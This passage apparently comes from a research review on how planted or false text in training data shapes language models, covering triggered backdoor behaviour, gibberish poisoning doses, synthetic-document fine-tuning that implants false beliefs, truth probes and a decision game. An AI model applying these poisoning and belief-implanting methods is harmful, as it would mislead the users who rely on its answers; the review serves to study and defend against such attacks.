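The count and share measures are both based on the assumption that clean text weakens a planted effect or leaves it unchanged. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean text strengthens the effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers. In the planted examples, the user was called Michael, and the lists, which contained no German, came from a copy of the same model told to answer only in German. The clean examples were similar lists that the original model had written for users with other names.

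A model trained on 5,000 planted examples alone never answered ordinary questions in German. A model trained on the same 5,000 plus 100,000 clean examples answered in German in 72% of tests that mentioned Michael, and never when the prompt gave a different name or no name. Training longer on the planted examples alone did not have this effect, so the extra training steps don't explain it.

In a second series, the researchers kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the planted fraction:

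| Planted fraction | Planted examples | German answers to prompts that mention Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 9,000 | 58.7% (the highest) |
| 100% | 30,000 | 0% |

The height and position of the peak varied between repeated experiments, but the rise and fall persisted. The number of planted examples also mattered, because the same planted fraction could produce the behaviour in a large set but not in a small one. With 100,000 clean examples, the model needed about 500 planted ones, or 0.5% of the total. Google's smaller Gemma-3-4b-it needed a few thousand in a set of 30,000.

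Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple regression model. In the planted examples, the name Michael and the task of continuing number lists always occur together, so the training data cannot show which of them goes with German. The penalty on large changes leads the model to attribute German to the task. Ordinary chat contains no number lists, so nothing shows there. Clean examples have the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The predicted strength of the behaviour in prompts that mention Michael is

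L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC)),

where P is the number of planted examples, C is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly the penalty resists each explanation. The term c/P is large when there are too few planted examples, and the last term is large when there are too few similar clean ones.

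With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and q = 1, 5,000 planted examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 clean ones raises it to 0.76. With only 500 planted examples, L cannot exceed 0.25 however much clean data there is, so a high L also requires a minimum number of planted examples. The formula predicts the position of the peak less well. For a fixed total, its two terms balance when about half the examples are planted, so L should peak there, but the measured peak was at 30%.

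This work concerns a behaviour rather than a fact, and its clean examples have a different effect from true statements. None of them mentions Michael, so they only rule out another explanation and don't contradict the link between Michael and German. A true statement about gold directly contradicts a false one, and in the experiments on claim share, more true statements meant fewer false answers. The effect also depends on the trigger. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German answers in all nine settings tested.

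Something similar could happen with facts if the false statements share a recognisable source. Suppose a synthetic corpus gives the wrong atomic number for gold only in documents with a distinctive heading, while other documents give the right one. The model might then learn to link the wrong number to that heading and still answer ordinary questions correctly. Clarke and colleagues did not test this. They fine-tuned language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and did not test pretraining.

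### The doses side by side

The table below converts the doses in these studies to the three measures. The corpus share counts all the false or planted text in that experiment's training data, and the claim share leaves out anything a model had read before. For a trigger, the claim share is the proportion, among documents containing the trigger, that show the planted behaviour. Several counts are estimates from earlier calculations, and the count for false comparisons assumes conversations of 50 tokens.

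| Study and planted material | Corpus share | Claim share | Count per claim or behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, 600 million parameters | 0.0035% | about 100% | 250 documents | Learned |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, 13 billion parameters | 0.00016% | about 100% | 250 documents | Learned |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, 13 billion parameters | 0.000065% | about 100% | 100 documents | Not learned |
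| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | 0.001% | about 100% | unknown (1 million tokens) | Learned |
| Zhang and colleagues, false comparisons | 0.1% (0.001% per claim) | unknown | about 20,000 conversations | Measurable shift |
| Alber and colleagues, vaccine misinformation | 0.001% | unknown | unknown (2,000 articles in total) | More harmful text |
| Churina and colleagues, known facts | about 10% | 10% | about 90 passages | 5–9% false answers |
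| Churina and colleagues, known facts | about 50% | 50% | about 450 passages | 27–33% false answers |
| Krestnikov, coherent false rules | about 50% | 50% | unknown (5,000 solutions in total) | No preference for the truth |
| *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* | unknown | probably 100% | 500 documents | Belief rate of 0.32 |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals, small Qwen models | 21% | 52% | 500 statements, read three times | False capital preferred in 18 of 33 cases |
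| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals, small Qwen models | 35% | 68% | 1,000 statements, read three times | False capital preferred in 33 of 33 cases |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals, Llama and Gemma | unknown | 100% | 128 presentations | False capital preferred in 12 of 12 cases |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfire posts | 1.8% | unknown | 100 passages | Arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers |
| Clarke and colleagues, German answers | 0.5% of examples | about 100% | about 500 examples | Smallest count that worked with 100,000 clean examples |

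## Which false claims are picked up more easily at the same dose?

Two false claims with the same claim share and exposure count can change a model by different amounts. Part of the difference comes from what the model already knows about the subject, and the rest depends on how the false text is written, which source it appears to come from, and whether it marks the claim as false. Most experiments on these factors fine-tune a finished model on invented facts, so that researchers can hold the dose fixed and change one feature at a time.

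### What the model already knows

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many pretraining documents mention both the subject of a factual question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more of these documents. *CoLoTa* (2025), a dataset of questions about obscure subjects, describes this link as causal as well as correlational. Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant documents. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that failures on rare facts persist, although scaling has improved average performance.

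These results suggest that models should pick up falsehoods about obscure subjects more easily, because they start out only slightly more likely to give the true answer than the false one. But Churina and colleagues report that models shifted further towards the false answer on concrete and common facts than on specialised or time-specific ones.

The evidence that false claims about concrete, familiar things are picked up more easily is thin. It consists of one sentence and a table that lists question numbers as "best" and "worst" in nine training runs. The question about the fastest animal (true answer "cheetah", false answer "tiger") is among the "best" in all nine. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained only on false statements, its preference score ended at −11.5, against an average of −7.3, so "best" probably means most strongly changed. But the hockey puck question is among the "worst"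 in seven of the nine runs, even though a puck is as concrete and familiar as a cheetah.

Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't contradict Kandpal and colleagues, who measured whether a model learns the truth in the first place. Churina and colleagues measured how far a large dose of recent false text moves a model that mostly knows the truth already. At that dose the older documents have little influence, and the outcome may depend more on how easily the model can produce the false answer. "Tiger", for example, is a common word that fits the question well. Their facts also come mostly from a list of general knowledge, so even the specialised ones are probably not rare in Kandpal and colleagues' sense. Prior support should matter more at small doses, which the experiment did not test.

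A clearer test of prior knowledge comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 synthetic documents about one false fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages, and repeated this for 24 facts. The dose was the same each time, but the facts differed in plausibility:

| Group | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
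|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Some news reports |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

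When the researchers challenged the model, it mostly stuck to the false claims in the first three groups but gave up the egregious ones much more easily. In the first group, the original model already tended to favour the false version, so some of the agreement after training was already there before it. The researchers had picked surprising real events, which made the claim that an event never happened sound more likely than the truth.

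The cheetah and gravity results seem inconsistent, since both facts are well known. This may be because few other facts depend on which animal runs fastest, whereas the law of gravity is tied to the orbits of planets, the length of a year and many physics problems. Counting only documents about the exact claim would not measure this support.

### Surprising details spread further

A false statement can also affect answers to unrelated questions. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted 1,320 short texts into training, one per experiment. Each text ended in one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion" or "Tajikistan". After training on the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion, a model also described polluted water, sand and human skin as vermilion.

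The researchers call this effect priming. They measured it as the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before training, averaged over unrelated prompts on the same theme. A model can have a high score and still give few wrong answers. If the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of sand is" rose from 0.00001 to 0.001, the score would be 100, but the model would give that answer only about once in a thousand samples.

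Sun and colleagues took eight measurements before training, and the best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the keyword in its original text. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001 and very little when it was higher. The texts included plain facts, exaggerations, falsehoods and scrambled words, so the result concerns how unexpected the keyword was, not whether the text was false. The 110 texts for each keyword shared the same test prompts and therefore the same starting probabilities, so dividing by a small number cannot explain the correlation within each keyword. The relationship held for three families of models.

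A copy of the text filled one of the eight places in each training batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches. The gap between more and less surprising keywords probably opens up over these repeated steps, because a more surprising keyword keeps receiving a strong push for longer. The first step does not explain the threshold, because the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token, and 1 − p is nearly the same when p is 0.001 (0.999) as when p is 0.01 (0.99).

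Surprising claims can therefore spread widely without being the claims the model holds most firmly. Slocum and colleagues designed their egregious claims to be surprising, and these were the easiest to dislodge. Sun and colleagues also reduced priming by 50–95%, while the model still learned the new text, either by expanding the text before training or by discarding the largest changes to the weights.

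### Style and spelling

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether a text's style changes how much a model learns from it. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting biographies, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, degree subjects and employers. One version appeared five times in one style, such as a newspaper's, and the other five times in another style, such as a novel's. They trained LLaMA2-7B on the whole set five times. Each version of a conflicting detail therefore had a claim share of 50% and an exposure count of 25.

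The score is the percentage of test statements where the model gave the version in the first style a higher probability. A model with no preference would score 50%.

| First style against second style | All five details | Birth date | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 59.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 56.5% |
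| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 55.7% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 55.0% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% | 52.9% | 49.5% |

Formal styles and correct spelling gave an advantage of about 9 to 14 points on average, but much of it came from birth dates. When the researchers wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the newspaper version still led the novel version overall (64.8%), but the figure for birth dates fell to 57.0% and the figure for degree subjects rose to 83.5%. The average is therefore more reliable than the result for any one detail.

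This advantage is modest compared with the effect of changing the share of false claims. In Krestnikov's experiments, which used different models and material, raising the share of coherent false solutions from 50% to 60% moved the preference by 19 points.

Style also mattered when nothing contradicted the text. Models learned facts faster from text in newspaper and scientific styles, and by the end of training they answered more questions about those facts correctly. This may have made it easier for models to learn the false claims in Alber and colleagues' medical articles, which imitated research papers.

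The strength of the preference varied between models. In preferring newspapers over social media, Pythia-6.9B scored 77.3%, while two Chinese models tested on translated text scored 57.2% and 60.1%. Among Pythia models, the preference grew with model size.

### Whether the source has been right before

Li and colleagues think models learn this preference because formal text agrees more often with the rest of the training data. To test this, they added invented newspaper names to the biographies. For some people, most of the neutral biographies supported the version from one group of newspapers. For other people, the only evidence was one biography from each group. The model favoured the better-supported group's version for these other people too, but it had no preference between the groups when the neutral biographies split evenly.

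The model could even learn to prefer issues of a single newspaper numbered below 1,000 when those were the more reliable ones. Its preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when the neutral biographies supported both styles equally, and reversed when they supported the novels nine times out of ten. These results come from fine-tuning on synthetic biographies, so they show that agreement with other text can create a preference, but not that it created the original one in pretraining.

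Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, had found a similar effect with random strings in place of newspapers. They replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions linking each alias to a person. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Only definitions with the first tag agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data. When they then trained the model on new definitions, with no questions to show which were right, it learned more from those with the first tag.

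The effect was small but consistent over 20 repeated runs. It first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters. The model also learned something from definitions with the unreliable tag, so a tag's bad record did not completely stop the model from learning a claim. In one test, the model learned new definitions with an unfamiliar tag better than those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, and the order reversed when they trained the model on all the data together.

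When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model took up wrong definitions with that tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable tag. A few errors in a source that is nearly always right can therefore influence a model more than true statements from an unreliable one.

### Claims marked as false

Many documents, such as fact-checks, repeat a false claim in order to reject it. These documents are accurate, but they still contain the words of the false claim, and next-token training adjusts the model on those words too.

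A label such as "this is false" can only affect what the model learns from the words after it, so its position matters. In "The atomic number of gold is 78. This is false", the model learns to predict "78" just as it would from an ordinary false statement. In "It is false that the atomic number of gold is 78", the label comes first, so the model can learn to limit "78" to sentences that open this way, though it may still answer "78" to a plain question.

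A debunking that also gives the true answer is safer than one that only denies the false claim. In the worst case, a model ignores labels that mark claims as false. Suppose a corpus has two documents that state the truth about an obscure subject and ten that debunk a hoax about it. For such a model, the false version makes up 10 of 12 statements (83%) if the ten only reject the hoax, but 10 of 22 (45%) if they also give the correct answer.

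Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a small test of negation. They replaced the random tags with the words "is" and "is not", so that some definitions denied that an alias meant a given person. When asked whom an alias stood for, the model gave the named person more often after "is" than after "is not". When asked about the person's details, such as the country where they lived, it showed no such difference, possibly because it had learned too little from either kind of definition to answer those questions.

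### Training on labelled falsehoods

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose using 5–10% of fine-tuning tokens for false claims that are labeled as false and paired with corrections. They compare this to a vaccine. They argue that models learn the forms that make misinformation persuasive, such as invented citations and questions with false premises, and that examples of false claims being rejected can teach a model to resist those forms.

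Their evidence comes from fine-tuning four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on 1,611 false claims that fact-checkers had reviewed, mixed with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers. The false claims made up 5% of the examples, but not necessarily 5% of the tokens. On average, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the models rejected 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8%. MMLU scores fell by only half a point.

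For one of the models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, they also varied the dose:

| Share of labelled falsehoods | TruthfulQA | New false claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

Most of the gain came by 5%. The difference in rejections between 10% and 20% is only three claims out of 200.

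The comparison has no control model fine-tuned on the ordinary questions alone. The 0% row is the untouched model, with the same scores as in the main experiment, so some of the gain may come from fine-tuning itself. The rejection test also contains only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. Raza and colleagues name excessive refusal as a risk, but the reported tests do not measure it.

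The gains partly carried over to new subjects. A model trained only on health falsehoods rejected 84.2% of new health claims, 68.5% of science claims and 61.8% of political claims. This somewhat supports the idea that models learn general patterns of rejection.

The experiment measures how a model responds when a user presents a false claim. None of these tests measures whether the model became more or less likely to believe the 1,611 labelled claims. The results also may not carry over to pretraining. In this kind of fine-tuning, developers often train the model only on its replies, so it isn't trained to write the false claim in the prompt. In pretraining, the model is trained on every token, including those in false claims.

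### What a curator can check before training

Someone who selects training data can see several of these features in a document, including its style, spelling, word order and the position of any label. In experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, tags had no effect on answers to direct questions unless the alias came before the person's name. This fits earlier findings that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". The false statement "The capital of Spain is Beijing" should therefore change answers to "What is the capital of Spain?" more than answers to "Which country has Beijing as its capital?"

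Other checks need the rest of the corpus. A curator can count the documents that contain both the subject and the true answer, as Kandpal and colleagues did. The curator can also check whether the false documents all repeat the same error, and compare a source's statements with other text to judge its reliability. The remaining errors in a reliable source still matter, since a model may learn them more readily.

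A curator can measure Sun and colleagues' keyword probability without new training, by running the document through an existing model and reading off the probability it assigns to the false detail. If that probability is very low, the claim may spread into unrelated answers. Sun and colleagues showed this for continued pretraining and instruction tuning. For a model trained from scratch, the curator would have to use an earlier model, whose probabilities may differ.

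These checks don't measure the size of the effect. The experiments mostly changed one feature at a time, so they don't show whether the effects of a formal style and a reliable source add up or overlap. The result also depends on the model and the training setup. In the experiments with tags, the difference between reliable and unreliable definitions shrank as the batches grew and nearly disappeared when each training step used the whole dataset, although the models also learned less overall.

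A small trial run may be the way to find the most vulnerable claims with the least compute. Churina and colleagues ranked questions in nine runs, using models from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and false shares from 10% to 100%, and mostly the same few questions appeared at each end of the list. The rankings suggest which claims a larger model might change its answer on first, but not the dose at which it would do so.

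## Does the model believe the false claim or only repeat it?

Churina and colleagues based their rankings on questions about the altered facts themselves. A changed answer can reflect either parroted recall or integrated belief. In parroted recall, the model repeats the false claim when the prompt resembles the training text, but the claim has little effect elsewhere. In integrated belief, the model also uses the claim in inferences, decisions and explanations that never mention it. This difference matters in practice because people ask assistants for a recipe, a plan or a briefing more often than for the underlying fact.

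"Belief" here describes behaviour. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) use the word for behaviour that stays consistent with a claim across many contexts, and leave open whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a partial replication of their work, describes models as having belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs, and treats choosing how to measure belief as the core problem.

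### Eight tests and their weak points

Suppose a model has read many documents that name Berlin as the capital of France. A tester could look for the false claim in eight ways:

| Test | Example | What a false answer can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Where does the French government sit?" | The claim is not tied to one wording | The new wording may still resemble the training text |
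| Another language | The same question in Russian | The claim is not tied to English | The model may just be weaker in Russian |
| Reversed question | "Which country has Berlin as its capital?" | The link works in both directions | Models often fail this test on true facts |
| Multi-step inference | "Which river runs through the French capital?" | The model builds on the claim | The model may recall the answer without using the capital |
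| Unstated consequence | "Plan a school trip to the French parliament" | The claim affects practical tasks | Many answers fit both versions |
| Challenge | "Are you sure? Check that again" | The claim survives counterarguments | Some models back down even when they are right |
| Free explanation | "Explain why Berlin is the capital" | The model can fit the claim to other knowledge | Models will often explain any answer they are given |
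| Internal truth probe | A classifier reads the model's internal activity | The model represents the claim as it represents true ones | The classifier may detect something other than truth |

Researchers have studied several of these tests separately. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2024) coined the term "reversal curse" for when models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". MQuAKE, a benchmark by Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), tests whether an edited fact carries over to questions that need several facts in sequence. RippleEdits, by Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), tests whether related facts change along with the edited one.

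A model can fail these tests without having resisted the falsehood. In the side experiment where a 1.5-billion-parameter model named the false capital on all 55 prompts, it still answered 10 of 11 reversed questions correctly. We would expect roughly this result from the reversal curse for any newly learned fact, true or false.

Multi-step questions have a similar problem, because the model must know every fact in the chain to answer. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu got no correct two-step answers in 180 attempts from any trained model, including those trained on true statements. None of the models had learned both facts that a question required, so the result did not show whether a model would combine them.

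A similar test included only questions that a truthfully trained model could answer, which left four prompts, all from a single model. Three asked about Chile's currency and one about France's. When told to give only the currency, the model correctly answered "Chilean peso" and "euro". When told to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "euro" for Chile, and "London" and then "pound sterling" for France.

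The same thing happened on a larger set of 231 questions to the three falsely trained models of that size. When the models named the capital first, they gave the false city's currency, continent or language in 63 answers, but in one when they answered directly. The truthful copies never did so. This suggests that a false fact with no visible effect on a short answer can change a longer one in which the model first writes the fact down.

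### Training on thousands of invented documents

The strongest evidence that models can integrate a false claim into their beliefs comes from synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers have a language model write many documents that take a false fact for granted, then train a finished model on them as if they were extra pretraining text.

Wang and colleagues started with a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true, and reduced it to key facts. For each fact, a language model listed the kinds of document that might mention it, then planned, wrote and revised specific documents. The researchers usually trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 of these documents, and repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model.

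The 12 false claims fell into three groups of four: events after the models' training data ended, earlier events, and egregious falsehoods. One claim about an earlier event was that a Delaware judge had upheld Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, which she had actually struck down. The egregious claims included an inverse cube law of gravity and instructions to bake cakes at 450°F with frozen butter, instead of at 350°F with room-temperature butter.

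They scored each claim with four tests:

1. A multiple-choice question about details of the false story, sometimes without the true version among the options.
2. A multiple-choice question with both the true and the false version among the options.
3. An open question, with a second language model judging which version the answer fits better.
4. A prompt that describes both versions in full and asks the model to reason about which is more likely.

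On the first three tests, the trained models moved towards the false version in every group. Scores on the fourth test fell as the claims became less plausible, and the models did not maintain the most egregious ones. After training on the false law of gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it to solve a physics problem. Under that law, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth, not a quarter. But when given both laws side by side, the same model identified the inverse-square law as correct.

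The first test can't show that the model prefers the falsehood when no option states the truth. The open-question scores leave out refusals, which makes them hard to compare before and after training. On questions about events, the original model refused about half the time and the trained model about a fifth, so the two scores cover different sets of answers.

### Using a claim and defending it

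Slocum and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, tested how deeply a model believes such claims. For the 24 false facts described earlier, they compared three ways of implanting a claim in Llama 3.3 70B: a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation), chosen as the most convincing of 20 candidates; AlphaEdit, which edits a model's weights directly; and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents.

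The researchers first tested whether the model used the false claim in related tasks. For the claim about baking temperature, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from a chain of guesses) of a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. The temperature affects the budget because ovens that run hotter wear out sooner. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each response fitted the true or the false version. The scores exclude ambiguous responses, so they give the share of clear responses that fitted the false version.

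Models given a persuasive system prompt and models trained on documents both used the false claims in these tasks, though less when the claims were egregious. Directly edited models mostly did not use the false claims. The false law of gravity affected one model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

The prompted models passed too, since a model told to assume something will also plan around it. Using a claim is therefore not enough to show that a model believes it. So the researchers told the models that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles, asked them to find the error in a passage containing the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

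Prompted models often abandoned the claim under these challenges. The models trained on documents held on to all but the egregious claims, and sometimes defended them with details from the invented documents. The model trained on the false law of gravity was again inconsistent, using the law to solve problems but finding the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce belief in the false facts either. The team implanted six of them in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, the reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but the model still settled on 450°F. The model rarely reversed its first conclusion, whether true or false. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model began repeating itself, so the result may not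 apply to systems that can reason usefully for much longer.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, researchers put the false fact in the system prompt and trained the model on a few hundred documents per fact, written as if the fact were true. This worked better than a prompt alone, but the model abandoned the false fact more easily under repeated objections than models fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about one fact. The document counts differ by a factor of at least 20, so the weaker effect could come from the smaller number of documents or from the method.

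The dose also limits how far these experiments apply to errors in ordinary training text. At 500 tokens each, 40,000 documents would contain 20 million tokens, all supporting one claim. That would be 0.02% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, or 20 times the lowest share in the medical study by Alber and colleagues, and that share covered the whole subject of vaccines. The documents also agree with each other and give reasons for the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that training on paraphrases of a single description carried over less well to new tasks than training on varied documents. A few hundred repetitions of the same false sentence, or scattered errors that contradict each other, should therefore produce less integration.

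A learned claim also affects a model's answers more when the question is close in meaning to the training text. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on questions further in meaning from those conversations, though the training still affected their results on a separate test of gender bias.

### What internal probes can and cannot show

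A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it processes a statement and predicts whether the statement is true. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. For all but the most egregious claims, the probe mostly labelled the false version true and the true version false, both in the prompted models and in the models trained on documents. The prompted models often gave up the same claims when challenged, so the probe doesn't distinguish a firmly held claim from one that the model is only assuming.

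The researchers then ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, using 20 false facts and 20 true facts that they had implanted, and 20 facts that they had not. They trained a probe on 59 of these facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. They included the implanted true facts to stop the probe from just learning to recognise which facts had been implanted through synthetic training.

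The stricter probe detected most of the false facts. It missed all the false events set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set earlier. The probe could not reliably distinguish these plausible claims from true ones. Detection doesn't prove that the model rejects a claim, because the synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up on traces of that style.

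A probe can also find information that has no effect on what the model writes. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied Minerva-7B, a model trained from scratch mainly on Italian and English text. Their probe distinguished true from false with 77% accuracy, but removing the pattern the probe relied on from the model's activity corrected no wrong answers. Removing the pattern linked to the false answer itself corrected 11 of 25 wrong answers, while removing a random pattern corrected none.

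Churina and colleagues copied internal activity from a clean model into their falsely trained models. Copying at a suitable late layer switched up to 56.8% of the false preferences back to the truth, but it worked less well for strong false preferences. This is weak evidence that the falsely trained models still held the correct facts, because the copied activity could have carried the clean model's answer.

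### A game that turns answers into decisions

Tian and Rizoiu asked whether a direct answer predicts a decision that depends on it. They devised a game called Guess the Capital, in which a fixed program makes the decision and only the model's answers can vary. One round works as follows:

1. The board has eight city cards: the country's true capital, the false one from training, and six others from a pool of 43 capitals.
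2. Each card has a code of seven ones and zeros. Any two codes differ in exactly four places.
3. The program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, one for each place in the code. Each question lists the four cities that have a 1 in that place and asks whether the country's capital is among them.
4. The program compares the probabilities of the answers "true" and "false". It also asks about the other four cities and subtracts the result, which cancels any general leaning towards one of the two words.
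5. The program chooses the card whose code differs from the seven answers in the fewest places. If cards tie, it uses the model's confidence in each answer.

The model never sees the whole board, and nothing in its training mentions the game. The program can recover from one wrong answer because the codes are so far apart. This example, with Berlin as the false capital of France, shows what happens when the model's answers are mixed:

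| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Berlin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The model's answers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Paris and Berlin differ on questions 1, 2, 5 and 6. The model answers two of these as if the capital were Berlin and two as if it were Paris. Its answers then differ from each of the three codes in two places, so the cards tie. One more mistake, on question 4, would make the program choose Rome. A model that gives mixed answers about two capitals can therefore lead the program to choose a third.

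The researchers trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country and played 25 boards for each country. They compared each model with its matched control. The figures are averages over five training runs:

| Model | False answer to direct questions | False card in the game, control | False card in the game, falsely trained | Rise (points) | Fall in game accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
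| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 10.3 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 3.8 | 5.3 |

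The models favoured the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions, but the false card gained only 1.7 to 14.4 points in the game. The direct questions therefore mostly measured something closer to rote recall than to integrated belief.

Part of this gap comes from the game's rules. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on the false claim gave the answer that fits the false capital on 42.4% of boards, compared with about 28% for clean models. The false card usually needs three of the four separating answers to win. If those answers were independent, a model that gave the false answer 42.4% of the time would do so on three or more of the four questions about 21% of the time, and a model that gave it 28% of the time would do so about 7% of the time. These are almost exactly the rates in the game. A system that based its decision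 on a single question would be wrong more often.

The rest of the gap appears before the program decides anything. The same model chose the false capital 94.5% of the time when it picked from eight cities, so the big drop came with the change to questions about list membership. The false training text used five templates for short sentences, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". It probably changed how the model completes sentences like these more than it changed the knowledge the model uses for other kinds of question.

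The game also revealed a difference between the doses of 1,000 and 4,000 false statements, which direct questions did not. In the six models trained at both doses, false choices rose more at 4,000, where they were 4.5 to 17.2 points above the control.

### Facts that pass the probe

A correct direct answer did not guarantee a correct decision. After 500 false statements, the 0.5-billion-parameter model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but on the boards for those cases its choices in the game shifted from the true card toward the false one. The shift was 6.1 percentage points beyond the normal disagreement between clean models, compared with 6.6 points for the facts that failed the probe. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was 2.8 points for facts that passed and 0.9 for facts that failed. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the probe results were of little use in identifying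 which decisions had changed.

Game accuracy fell in all eight models, by 3.3 to 26.4 points against the matched control. In most, accuracy fell by more than false choices rose, because some wrong choices were other cards. Mixed answers explain much of this in the smallest model. Its accuracy on questions that separated the true capital from the false one fell from 68.7% to 54.7%, while accuracy on questions that put both on the same side rose slightly.

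Gemma-2-9B showed a different pattern, at least in a separate run with 128 false statements per country. Its accuracy fell by 13 points on the separating questions and by 19 points on the others, whose answers don't depend on which capital the model believes is correct. Many of Gemma's errors therefore probably occurred because it became worse at the task in general, and it declined more after false training than after true training. Later training on the true capitals restored direct answers more reliably than decisions in the game.

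### A story that spreads without its number

Guess the Capital changes one isolated fact, but real misinformation usually comes as a story. In the bushfire study, Tian and Rizoiu used Facebook posts that distorted a police update of 6 January 2020. The police said that 183 people had faced legal action over fire offences since November. Some of them received only a caution, and 24 were charged with deliberately lighting fires. The posts claimed that more than 180 people had been arrested for arson.

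The researchers trained a small Qwen model on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, with three runs of each. They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings, using 12 prompts that never contained the false claim. As mentioned earlier, the models trained on the false posts asserted that there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers. Models trained on the corrected posts did so in 3 of 36, and those trained on neutral text in 1 of 36. The model without any of this training never did.

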